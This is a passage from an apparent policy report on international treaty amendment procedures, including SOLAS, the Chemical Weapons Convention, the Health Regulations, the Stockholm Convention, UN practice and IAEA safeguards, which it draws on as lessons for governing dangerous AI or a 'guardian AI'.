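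The number of producers also matters less than it first appears. Farmers in many countries used methyl bromide and had more reason than the chemical companies to defend it. Industrialised countries still phased out most uses, though they relied heavily on critical-use exemptions. For HFCs, the parties had to agree on limits for a growing global cooling market when substitutes existed for many uses but not all. They did so through the Kigali Amendment, which is therefore evidence about the wider treaty more than about Article 2(9).

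Favourable conditions alone cannot explain why the adjustments took effect sooner than the amendments. At four meetings, the same governments approved both by consensus, often for similar chemicals made by the same companies. The adjustments still took effect 9 to 19 months earlier, and they applied to all parties at once. This comparison of the two procedures is imperfect, because the amendments also dealt with matters such as the fund and trade licences, which may have needed more work by national governments.

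Those conditions probably explain why the parties could agree. Article 2(9) quickly made what they agreed binding, and it gave opponents no second chance to delay during ratification. The parties have never had to use it to outvote a determined minority. A limit on dangerous AI might provoke that kind of opposition, especially if a state believed that the banned system would give it a military advantage and that no safer system could replace it.

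## How dissenting states are handled: silence, opt-outs and withdrawal

The Montreal Protocol does not let states opt out of adjustments, but other treaties have detailed rules for states that are outvoted or never respond. A dissenting state may be able to block a change, exempt itself while the others go ahead, or withdraw. The rules on silence matter at least as much, because many governments never respond, as the IAEA's two pending amendments show.

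| Procedure | If a state stays silent | If one state objects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-at-sea convention, technical rules | The change binds it | The others go ahead without the objector |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes | The change binds it | The parties decide together, and the result binds the objector too |
| International Health Regulations | The change binds it | The others go ahead without the objector |
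| Stockholm Convention, 168 parties | The change binds it | The others go ahead without the objector |
| Stockholm Convention, 18 other parties | The change does not bind it | No objection is necessary |
| IAEA Statute | Silence delays the amendment | The objector may leave |

### Tacit acceptance in the safety-at-sea convention

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers matters such as lifeboats, fire protection and radio. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers it. The present version, from 1974, introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough parties object in time (IMO, *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*).

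The older rule, in the 1960 version, required two-thirds of the parties to explicitly accept an amendment, as the IAEA does. Governments adopted amendments in six years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. The 1974 conference put those amendments into a new treaty and changed the rule.

Under Article VIII, an amendment first needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, which is open to every party to the convention for this purpose. An amendment to the technical rules in the annex then counts as accepted after two years, unless the committee chooses a different period of at least one year, according to the text on the maritime law database i-law. It takes effect six months after acceptance.

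An amendment fails if enough parties object before the deadline. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, which reproduces the convention, gives the threshold as either more than one-third of the parties or parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. The tonnage threshold protects the states whose ships would have to change. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, so they and one or two other large registers could defeat an amendment that every other party supported.

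If too few states object to block an amendment, it takes effect but does not bind those that objected. A state that accepts the amendment but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year.

The UK government's *Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) reprints a change to the rules on life-saving equipment that followed a typical timetable. The committee adopted it in May 2014 and gave governments until 1 July 2015 to object. It took effect on 1 January 2016, about 19 months after adoption. That was about three months longer than the IAEA's first amendment took with explicit acceptances. The advantage of tacit acceptance is that everyone knows the date in advance, and governments cannot delay it by failing to act.

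By 2021 governments had amended SOLAS 58 times and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times, according to IMO figures that Bélanger and Morin cite. That is about four sets of amendments a year since the convention entered into force in 1980. The pace burdened shipbuilders and crews, and IMO now tries to bring most SOLAS amendments into force together every four years.

Treating silence as agreement weakens consent. A maritime ministry with three officials may not have studied an amendment before the deadline, and the right to object does little for a government that has not noticed the amendment. Bélanger and Morin report that some analysts worry states with limited diplomatic capacity could be bound by obligations they never agreed to.

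The drafters limited this risk by keeping some subjects out of the procedure. An amendment to the convention's articles, or to the annex's first chapter, needs explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and binds only those that accept it. The articles set out the tacit acceptance procedure itself, so governments cannot extend it to new subjects by staying silent. The convention also avoids the IAEA's problem with new members, because under Article X of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)*, a state that joins after an amendment is deemed accepted joins the amended version.

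### The 90-day rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical arms and has 193 parties. Its Article XV separates amendments from technical changes and gives a state far more power to block an amendment than a technical change.

Only a special conference can consider an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the US government's copy of the article, *cwc treaty article 15*. The conference meets if at least one-third of the parties, now 65, support holding it within 30 days of receiving the proposed text. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none against. It takes effect for all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it. One state can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and never ratifying it. The parties have never amended the convention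 this way.

Technical and administrative changes to the annexes follow a shorter route, which some drafts of AI treaties copy:

1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
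3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved.
4. If anyone objects, all the parties decide at their next regular conference, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval.

An objection therefore forces a debate and a vote, but it neither blocks the change nor exempts the objector. This makes the convention's procedure somewhat slower but keeps all parties under the same rules, which matters when inspectors have to check the same list of chemicals everywhere.

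The first changes to that list tested the procedure. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. The convention already prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its schedules, the lists that determine what states must declare and open to inspection, did not include Novichoks. In October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, then made its own proposal.

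The Council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019. Russia objected within the 90 days, so the change could not pass by silence. Russia later narrowed its own proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference of all parties adopted both proposals by consensus. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. Without an objection, the process could have taken about a year.

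The case is encouraging in one respect, because Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, opposed a change connected with an attack that other governments blamed on it, yet joined a consensus on that change within a year. Russia had no veto, and the other parties could have outvoted it. But the delay also gave Russia time to bring its own additions to the same conference, so the parties never found out how it would have reacted to losing a vote. The additions were also easy to accept for a state that denied having such weapons. A state openly relying on a newly restricted technology would have had more to lose.

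The procedure depends on important changes not being treated as technical ones. The Council first examines whether a proposal qualifies, and the conference decides if a party objects. The drafters settled some cases in advance. They put all changes to the chemical schedules under this procedure and excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice on another's territory. Extending inspectors' powers in these inspections therefore requires the much harder amendment procedure.

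### Rejections of the 2024 health amendments

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to diseases that could spread between countries. According to a European Union decision summarising Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, amendments to the regulations enter into force for all members except those that notify the Director-General of a rejection or reservation in time.

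In 2022 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, shortened the timetable for future amendments. They would take effect 12 months after notification instead of 24, and states would have 10 months to reject them instead of 18. The Assembly adopted the first large package under the new timetable by consensus on 1 June 2024. It created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out the Regulations, and a mechanism to coordinate funding.

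Eleven states rejected the package: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four (Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States) seem to have rejected it for political reasons, mainly fear of interference with national sovereignty.

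Joining a consensus may commit a government to very little, as the American case shows. The United States started the process in January 2022 by proposing a broad set of amendments, and its delegates joined the consensus in 2024. After a change of president, it sent its rejection in July 2025 (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, Reuters), one day before the deadline.

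The shorter timetable probably increased the number of rejections. If a government whose constitution requires a parliamentary vote stays silent, the amendment may bind it before parliament has met, so it has to reject the amendment provisionally even if it supports the change. Eighteen months would have given some of the seven enough time to avoid a provisional rejection. Four states, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected the 2022 change itself and so kept the older timetable, under which the 2024 amendments could not take effect for them before September 2026.

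Even so, the amendments became binding on about 180 of the Regulations' 196 parties on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after adoption. The IAEA's Board amendment has still not entered into force after 27 years. Slow parliaments have held up the IAEA amendment for every member, whereas they delayed the Regulations' amendments only for their own countries.

Letting states reject amendments creates uncertainty about who must do what. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the states that rejected the amendments will not have accepted that level of alert, though they would still be subject to the older category of international health emergency. It is also unclear whether they can sit on the new committee, which is open to "all States Parties".

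A state can accept an amendment with a reservation, but the Assembly can object by majority vote if it finds the reservation incompatible with the Regulations' purpose. The amendment then does not bind that state until it withdraws the reservation. The Assembly cannot object in this way to an outright rejection, so a government that dislikes one paragraph may find it simpler to refuse the whole package.

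### Opting out and opting in under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals is the best evidence of how much the default matters, because it has two defaults. A newly listed substance becomes binding on most parties one year after the UN notifies them, unless they refuse it in writing. But a state could declare on joining that each addition would bind it only once it had ratified it. According to the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 18 of the 186 parties have such a declaration in force, including Australia, Canada, China, India and Russia.

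The parties to the Stockholm Convention listed three more substances in 2023: the pesticide methoxychlor, the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus and UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The listings took effect on 26 February 2025, according to the Convention's status page. Of the 168 parties that were bound unless they opted out, only six refused any of the three, and only Britain refused methoxychlor. According to the United Nations' record, none of the 18 parties that are bound only if they opt in has accepted these listings, and two of them, Slovenia and South Korea, have accepted the listing of a chemical added in 2022.

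Some of this difference comes from the states themselves. A government that insisted on opting in may have been more reluctant from the start, or may have a constitution that requires a vote. But reluctance alone is unlikely to explain why coverage is almost complete in one group and absent in the other. Canada, for example, waited up to 11 years to deal with several additions made from 2011 to 2019, then accepted them in a single batch in May 2022, so it had no general objection to new listings.

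By May 2026 Australia had still accepted none of the additions, and India had accepted only the eight that Bélanger and Morin counted, all on one day in December 2020. Those eight additions cover seven substances because the parties listed one chemical twice, under different annexes. China had raised its total from 11 to 17 by ratifying the 2015 and 2017 additions in March 2023. It was still reviewing the 2019 additions, according to *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, a page by Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department.

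Australia's count of zero acceptances makes its policy look more permissive than it is. NSW EPA's *THREE PFAS CHEMICALS BANNED THIS WEEK* (2025) announced that a national ban on importing, exporting and manufacturing three "forever chemicals", PFOA, PFOS and PFHxS, took effect in July 2025. All three are among the Stockholm additions that Australia has not accepted, so counts of acceptances exaggerate the practical gaps. The other parties still have no legal commitment from Australia, so a later government could lift the ban without breaking the treaty.

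Opt-outs by the remaining parties have often been temporary. The European Union refused the flame retardant HBCDD in November 2014 because its own legislation was not ready. It promised to accept by August 2015, missed that date, and withdrew the refusal in April 2016. New Zealand took six years to withdraw its refusal of the 2009 additions. Japan refused the 2019 additions and accepted them one at a time, in 2023 and 2025. Opting out gave these governments time to change their laws without delaying other parties, although the convention did not require them to withdraw their refusals.

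Even when few countries refuse a listing, companies in those countries can keep making the chemical, and these pollutants travel long distances in air and water. The parties tolerate this because each additional country that stops using a chemical reduces total pollution, whereas a single country opting out might be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous AI.

### Leaving instead of accepting

A state that can neither block a change nor opt out of it may still be able to leave. Article XVIII.D of the IAEA Statute lets a member withdraw whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment, by written notice to the United States as depositary. This right mattered most in the Agency's early years, because the same article has let members withdraw for any reason since 1962, five years after the Statute came into force.

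Withdrawal keeps the rules uniform, because every state that remains is bound by the same Statute. It also respects consent, at least formally. But a government must weigh one disputed change against everything else the organisation provides. Few members that disliked a 43-seat Board would give up their vote, their chance of a seat and the Agency's technical help to avoid it. The right to leave therefore protects states against an amendment that destroys the value of membership, but gives them little protection against lesser ones.

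Leaving also does not necessarily end a state's obligations. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA in June 1994 during a dispute over inspections. The Agency maintained that its inspection agreement with North Korea, which rested on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was still in force. Withdrawing from a guardian AI's charter might change even less. If the guardian's task was to stop dangerous AI anywhere in the world, it could not exempt countries that left, because any developer could then move to one. A state that withdrew would lose its vote but remain under the guardian's power.

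The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. The League of Nations had allowed members to withdraw on two years' notice, and a member that rejected an amendment to the League's Covenant was not bound by it but lost its membership. After members left the League in the 1930s, the drafters at San Francisco did not want to draw attention to the option of leaving. But smaller states had no veto, so they would be joining an organisation whose Charter others could amend over their objections.

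The compromise was a declaration by the committee on membership, which the conference approved in June 1945. It called continued cooperation the members' highest duty, but added that the UN would not compel a state to stay in exceptional circumstances. For example, a member might leave if an amendment it had not supported changed its rights and obligations and it felt unable to accept the result, or if the necessary majority adopted an amendment that then failed to obtain the ratifications it needed.

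In the second example, if a permanent member vetoed a reform that two-thirds of the members had adopted, members of that majority could withdraw. The declaration's legal force is uncertain because it is not part of the Charter, but it is good evidence of what the founders intended. Under general treaty law, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause if the parties meant to allow it.

No state has used either ground for withdrawal. Portugal and South Africa did not ratify the 1963 amendments but stayed in the UN when those amendments took effect. Supporters of a larger Security Council have also stayed, although three decades have passed without an enlargement. A threat to leave is persuasive only when the other members want that state to stay, and leaving would have hurt these supporters more than it hurt the permanent members.

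Indonesia is the only member to have announced its withdrawal from the UN. It did so in January 1965, after Malaysia, with which it was in armed conflict, took a seat on the Security Council. The Charter gave the Secretariat no procedure for withdrawal, so officials removed Indonesia's nameplate and flag and waited. In September 1966, under new leadership, Indonesia told the UN that it would resume full cooperation. The Assembly's president treated the absence as a pause in cooperation, no member objected, and Indonesia took its seat again without applying for readmission.

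## Change without amending the text

Indonesia took back its UN seat in 1966, although the Charter has no procedure for a member that leaves and returns. UN members have settled much larger questions the same way, by changing their practice rather than the text. The IAEA's inspections have also expanded greatly since 1961, though its members have never amended the Statute's articles on safeguards.

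### Abstention and the Namibia opinion

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means that a permanent member can block a resolution by abstaining. The Council has not applied the rule that way since 1946, when it treated a resolution about Franco's Spain as adopted even though the Soviet Union had abstained.

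South Africa challenged this practice in 1970. It was still ruling Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate there, and the Council asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, about the legal consequences. Britain and the Soviet Union abstained on the request, so South Africa argued that the request was invalid and that the Court had no power to answer it.

The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected this argument. The Council's presidents and members, especially the permanent members, had long and consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to a resolution. A permanent member that wanted to stop a resolution had only to vote against it. The judges added that UN members had generally accepted the practice, and that it had continued unchanged after Article 27 was amended in 1965.

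That amendment also meant that, under this practice, a resolution could pass without any permanent member voting in favour. In the old Council, a resolution needed seven votes and there were only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to support it. Since 1965, the votes of nine of the ten elected members have been enough if no permanent member votes against. In December 1973, the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference with the votes of the ten elected members, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

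The Security Council's practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto was easy to accept because the states that could have resisted it lost nothing. Each permanent member kept its veto and gained a way to let a resolution pass without endorsing it.

The same opinion shows how practice can weaken a rule. Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes, and South Africa complained that the Council had ignored this. The International Court of Justice replied that the duty arises only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation". A permanent member can therefore often vote in its own case, as long as the Council never calls the matter a dispute.

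### The Chinese and Russian seats

Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the permanent members of the Security Council. The People's Republic of China has held the first seat since 1971, and Russia has held the second since 1991.

China was already a UN member, so the Assembly transferred its seat by deciding which government represented it. Throughout the 1960s the Assembly had classed this as an "important question" that needed a two-thirds majority, and in 1970 a proposal to seat Beijing therefore failed despite winning by 51 votes to 49. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against applying the two-thirds rule. It then recognised the People's Republic by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, which would have met the two-thirds threshold anyway.

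This is the only time a government holding a permanent seat has lost it against its will. The government in Taipei could have blocked a Charter amendment by refusing to ratify it, but it had no veto in the Assembly. The precedent is narrow because it depended on two rival governments claiming to represent the same state. The 1971 resolution is also ambiguous. Beijing maintains that it settled Taiwan's status, while the United States and others reply that it decided only who represents China at the UN.

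Russia took over the Soviet Union's UN seat without a vote. On 21 December 1991, leaders of 11 former Soviet republics agreed that Russia should continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. President Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General by letter three days later. No member objected, and officials changed the nameplate.

UN members could have rejected such a claim. When Serbia and Montenegro tried to continue Yugoslavia's membership in 1992, the Council and the Assembly refused and told the new federation to apply for admission, which it did only in 2000. In Russia's case, governments had strong reasons to avoid a fight over the seat of a collapsing nuclear power. Because they never voted, no resolution sets out the legal grounds for Russia holding the seat. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine argued that Russia had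 never lawfully obtained it.

### Uniting for Peace and the debate after a veto

The Assembly has twice given itself a procedure for responding to the veto. The first came out of the Korean War. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when the war began in June 1950, so the Council could recommend military help for South Korea. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, further resolutions on the war faced a Soviet veto.

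In November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to five, with two abstentions. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not sitting, a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and so can the Council, by a procedural vote that no permanent member can veto.

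The Soviet Union objected that the resolution rewrote the Charter. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council, and Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing with. Supporters answered that the Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive, and that the Assembly could only recommend.

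The Soviet position did not last. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis, the Soviet Union voted with the majority to call an emergency session, which created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. When France and the Soviet Union later refused to pay for peacekeeping, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were expenses of the organisation.

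The Court decided in 1962, by nine votes to five, that they were. According to a commentary by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the Assembly elects, the Court read "expenses" broadly and "action" narrowly in light of UN practice. The Court also noted that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give it the last word on the Charter's meaning, so each UN organ must judge its own powers, at least initially.

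France and the Soviet Union still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member two years in arrears loses its vote in the Assembly, but in 1964 the Assembly avoided almost all voting for a whole session so that nobody had to enforce the rule. The United States stopped trying to get it enforced in 1965. Even when an organ widens its own powers by interpretation and a court approves, a great power that rejects the result may be as hard to compel as one that rejects an amendment.

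The second procedure dates from 26 April 2022. The day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia had vetoed a resolution demanding its withdrawal. Liechtenstein then introduced a text that had 83 sponsors and passed without a vote (UN Geneva, 2022). The Assembly's president informed the Security Council by letter that the Assembly must now hold a debate within ten working days of any veto (UN General Assembly, 2022). The state that cast the veto is entitled to speak first.

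The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) relies on powers the Assembly already had, above all its right under Article 10 to discuss anything within the Charter's scope. It therefore has a firmer legal basis than Uniting for Peace, but it does less. A veto still defeats the resolution, though the state that casts it is expected to explain its vote to the other members. China and Russia were the first to do so, in June 2022, after vetoing sanctions on North Korea.

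### The growth of IAEA safeguards

The IAEA Statute lets the Agency apply safeguards to its own projects and, when states ask, to their other nuclear activities. The Statute leaves most of the detail to agreements between the Agency and each state. The Board of Governors has rewritten the standard terms of those agreements several times.

| Standard document | Board approval | What the safeguards cover |
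|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | 1961 | Individual reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat |
| INFCIRC/66 | 1965, extended in 1966 and 1968 | Individual reactors of any size, then reprocessing and fuel plants |
| INFCIRC/153 | 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use in a state |
| INFCIRC/540 (Model Additional Protocol) | 1997 | The same material, with wider reporting and access to related sites |

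The largest step came from another treaty, the NPT, which transformed the IAEA's work without an amendment to the Statute. Before the NPT, a state could put one imported reactor under inspection and keep inspectors out of the plant next door. The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, so the IAEA needed a new kind of agreement, which the Board approved in 1971. More than 180 states now have one.

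Iraq exposed a weakness in these comprehensive agreements. It was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a nuclear centre the Agency had been inspecting. Routine inspections had mainly checked that declared material was still there, and were poorly suited to finding undeclared material.

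The Agency responded by separating what it could do under existing agreements from what needed fresh consent. Those agreements gave it the right to ensure that safeguards applied to *all* nuclear material, and the Board took this to include looking for undeclared material. Inspectors could therefore take environmental samples, for example, at places they were already entitled to visit. But no reading of the agreements would let them into a workshop that made centrifuge parts and held no uranium.

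The Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, supplied the missing powers. A state that accepts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and manufacturing. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, but sometimes with only two when they are already at a nuclear site.

The Board could approve the model additional protocol but could not require states to accept it, because each additional protocol is a separate treaty between the Agency and a state. Many states need their parliaments' approval to join one. The Statute gives the Board no power to add to a state's obligations, and the NPT, which predates the protocol, requires safeguards but does not mention it. Governments that want to make the protocol compulsory for NPT parties have never persuaded the others that the treaty already requires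 it.

More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force, about twice as many as have accepted the Board amendment of 1999. The protocol imposes much heavier obligations on a government than a few extra Board seats would, so the need for explicit consent cannot by itself explain why the amendment stalled. A protocol takes effect for each state as soon as that state completes its own procedure, regardless of what other states do.

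The drawback is that states can refuse to join, including those that other governments most want to inspect. Roughly 40 countries with comprehensive agreements have no protocol in force, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not even signed one by 2025. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when its dispute with Western governments worsened.

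### The legal basis

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, practice can affect a treaty's meaning. Article 31(3)(a) requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means. Article 31(3)(b) requires them to also take account of later practice in applying the treaty, if it establishes that the parties agree on an interpretation.

The International Law Commission completed 13 conclusions on these rules in 2018, and the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces them. Conclusion 12 applies the rules to the founding treaties of international organisations and allows an organisation's own practice to contribute to their interpretation. Under Conclusion 10, not every party has to take part in a practice, and a party's silence may count as acceptance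 "when the circumstances call for some reaction".

This test is looser than tacit acceptance under the safety-at-sea convention, under which a government receives a text and a deadline before its silence has any effect. A government that says nothing about a developing practice may receive neither, and may learn from a court years later that its silence counted as agreement.

Two-thirds of UN members can amend the Charter over the objections of the rest if the permanent members agree, but practice counts under Article 31(3)(b) only if it shows the agreement of all the parties, so one party's open objection can stop it from counting. In a 2014 whaling case, Australia and New Zealand relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. As the International Law Commission recounts, the International Court of Justice found that many of those resolutions had passed without Japan's support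 and so could not show that all the parties agreed. Practice that some parties oppose can still help an interpreter, but it carries less weight.

### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

In 1966 the International Law Commission proposed an article under which the parties could modify a treaty by practice alone. The conference that drafted the Vienna Convention deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Some governments feared constitutional problems, since a country might become bound by terms its parliament had not approved.

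Lawyers still disagree about what the deletion meant. Many writers conclude that states merely left the question out of the Convention, and that customary law allows parties to modify a treaty through practice they all agree on. But the International Court of Justice has never expressly held that practice modified a treaty, although it has adopted readings that are hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words. Some commentators read the Namibia opinion as implying that the Council's practice had modified Article 27(3), but the judges described the practice only as an interpretation.

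The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in accepting that states can change a treaty without amending its text. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 expressly permitted the death penalty. By 2010 all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, and all but three of the signatories had ratified. The court found that these figures, together with a consistent moratorium on executions, strongly indicated that the states had amended the original article. The World Trade Organization's rules, by contrast, forbid rulings that add to or reduce members' obligations, and its appeal judges have rejected interpretations that would modify a commitment.

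The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions are in line with the cautious courts. Conclusion 7 presumes that parties mean to interpret a treaty, not amend it, and states that amendment by practice "has not been generally recognized". In its commentary, the Commission gives growing weight to the principle that parties should not use informal means to bypass a treaty's amendment procedure. It also concedes that the line between interpretation and amendment is sometimes difficult or impossible to draw.

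That presumption is awkward because, if a court can almost always call a change an interpretation, the parties can make large changes without using the amendment procedure. The caution about informal amendment then restricts what a change can be called more than it restricts the change itself.

In 2011, the Basel Convention's parties came very close to amending the treaty by interpretation when they fixed the number of ratifications needed for their ban on waste exports. The amendment clause required ratification by three-quarters of "the Parties who accepted" the amendment. The UN's lawyers, who advised on how to count, favoured using the number of parties at the time of each ratification. The parties instead chose a fixed count, an interpretation that lowered the threshold in the amendment clause itself. They adopted it by consensus after debating whether it required a formal amendment,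 and Japan accepted it for that one case only.

### New treaties beside an old one

States can also leave a treaty as it is and negotiate a new one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids states to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. Its parties have never amended it, although Article XV makes this fairly easy. Only a simple majority of the parties must accept an amendment, and it binds only those that accept it.

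Governments developed space law after the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 by writing more treaties: one on rescuing astronauts in 1968, one on liability for damage in 1972 and one on registering spacecraft in 1975. Each added detail to a general rule in the 1967 treaty, and many states joined them. A fourth, the Moon Agreement of 1979, went further by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than 20 states are parties to it, and none of the leading space powers is among them. Governments can avoid a treaty's amendment rule by writing a new treaty, but they still need the most important states to join it.

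Since then the main changes have come through practice. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its companies own what they mine in space. In 2020 it launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles. More than 50 governments have signed them, affirming that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. Russia has criticised this approach. Fewer than half of the treaty's parties have signed, so under the 2018 conclusions the signatories' view is evidence of what the treaty means but does not settle it. Companies may still settle the matter in practice if enough of them start mining before anyone objects effectively.

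### Adaptability and accountability

Informal change has kept both the UN and the IAEA working when formal amendment would have been slow or impossible. An amendment on abstentions would have taken years and achieved nothing beyond what the Council had already done. An amendment to replace "Republic of China" in 1971 would have failed, because the government in Taipei could have vetoed it. The IAEA began using environmental sampling within a few years of the discoveries in Iraq, without waiting for any government to ratify a new text.

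Practice can most easily change the meaning of vague words such as "concurring" or "action". Article 23, however, fixes the Council at 15 members and names five permanent ones, so it cannot be read to allow a sixth permanent member. This is one reason supporters of a larger Council still need an amendment.

The main drawback of changing a treaty without amending it is that nobody may ever visibly decide to change it. An amendment has a text, a recorded vote and a date on which it takes effect, and in many countries parliament has to approve it, but a practice may have none of these. In 1999 NATO's governments adopted a new strategic concept that included military operations beyond the defence of members' territory. A left-wing party in the German parliament argued that this amounted to a new treaty and needed parliament's consent. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2001 that the governments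 had developed the existing treaty without amending it, so parliament had no right to a vote.

Officials, as well as governments, can drive such changes. In the 2000s the IAEA's secretariat began to plan inspections around everything it knew about a country, instead of working mainly from a standard list for each type of facility. In 2012 Russia and other members complained that the Board had never approved this method and that it might let inspectors treat states unequally. The secretariat had to explain the method in two long reports, in 2013 and 2014. Members could hold the secretariat to account because they controlled the agency's budget and elected its Board. That check would be much weaker over a guardian AI interpreting its own mandate.

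The WTO's founding agreement offers a way to make interpretation visible. Only the members can adopt binding interpretations, and each one needs a three-quarters majority. They may not use this power to undermine the amendment rules. The procedure produces a dated text that governments have to take responsibility for. But the members adopted no interpretations this way in the organisation's first 25 years, and most questions about what the agreements meant went to its judges instead.

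## Whether written amendment rules predict how often treaties change

These three treaties are too few to show whether written amendment rules usually affect how often treaties change, but researchers have also compared rules with amendment records across hundreds of environmental treaties and national constitutions.

### Environmental treaties with and without amendment rules

Bélanger and Morin collected 691 environmental treaties among three or more states, signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half of them (335) have rules for their own amendment. Those 335 contain 491 separate procedures, because many have one rule for the main text and another for annexes, such as lists of protected species.

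States had amended the treaties with explicit amendment rules 1.42 times on average, and those without them 0.10 times. Among treaties amended at least once, the averages were 5.58 with rules and 2.33 without. These figures imply that states had amended only about a quarter of the treaties with rules and about 4 per cent of the others.

The contrast does not show that amendment rules cause change. Drafters have most reason to include a rule when they expect to revise the treaty, for example because new research will make a list of pollutants out of date. Treaties with rules also have more members, with a median of 13 parties compared with six for treaties without them. A larger group has more reason to agree on a procedure in advance because it can't meet and renegotiate as easily as six governments can.

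The age of the treaties probably has the opposite effect. Until the end of the 1960s, about a third of new environmental treaties had amendment rules, but by the early 2000s almost 70 per cent did. Treaties with amendment rules tend to be younger, so governments have had less time to amend them.

### Four types of procedure

Bélanger and Morin sorted the procedures by how much power they leave to a single unwilling state.

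Under a **hard veto**, an amendment takes effect only when every party has consented, and it then binds them all. For example, the 2013 agreement on oil spills in the Arctic can be amended only if all parties agree in writing. An amendment enters into force 120 days after the last party confirms that it has completed its domestic procedures.

Under a **soft veto**, each party can block the adoption of an amendment, but a party that lets it pass can still choose not to be bound by it. Amendments to the 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture need a consensus of the parties present and then ratification by two-thirds of all parties, and they bind only the states that ratify. A government can therefore join the consensus and never ratify, which spares it the embarrassment of blocking a popular text.

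Under a **soft majority**, no state can stop the others from adopting an amendment, but each can refuse to be bound by it. Parties to the UN's 1992 climate convention can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. The amendment enters into force once three-quarters of the parties accept it, but only for those that accept. Refusals quickly divide such a treaty. If two of six parties refuse an amendment, the old text still governs relations between nine of the 15 pairs of parties.

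Under a **hard majority**, an outvoted state must accept the change or leave. The 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement gives timber producers and consumers 1,000 votes per group and requires a majority in each. Once enough members have accepted an amendment, the rest have 90 days to accept it or lose their membership.

| Type | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
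|---|---|---|---|
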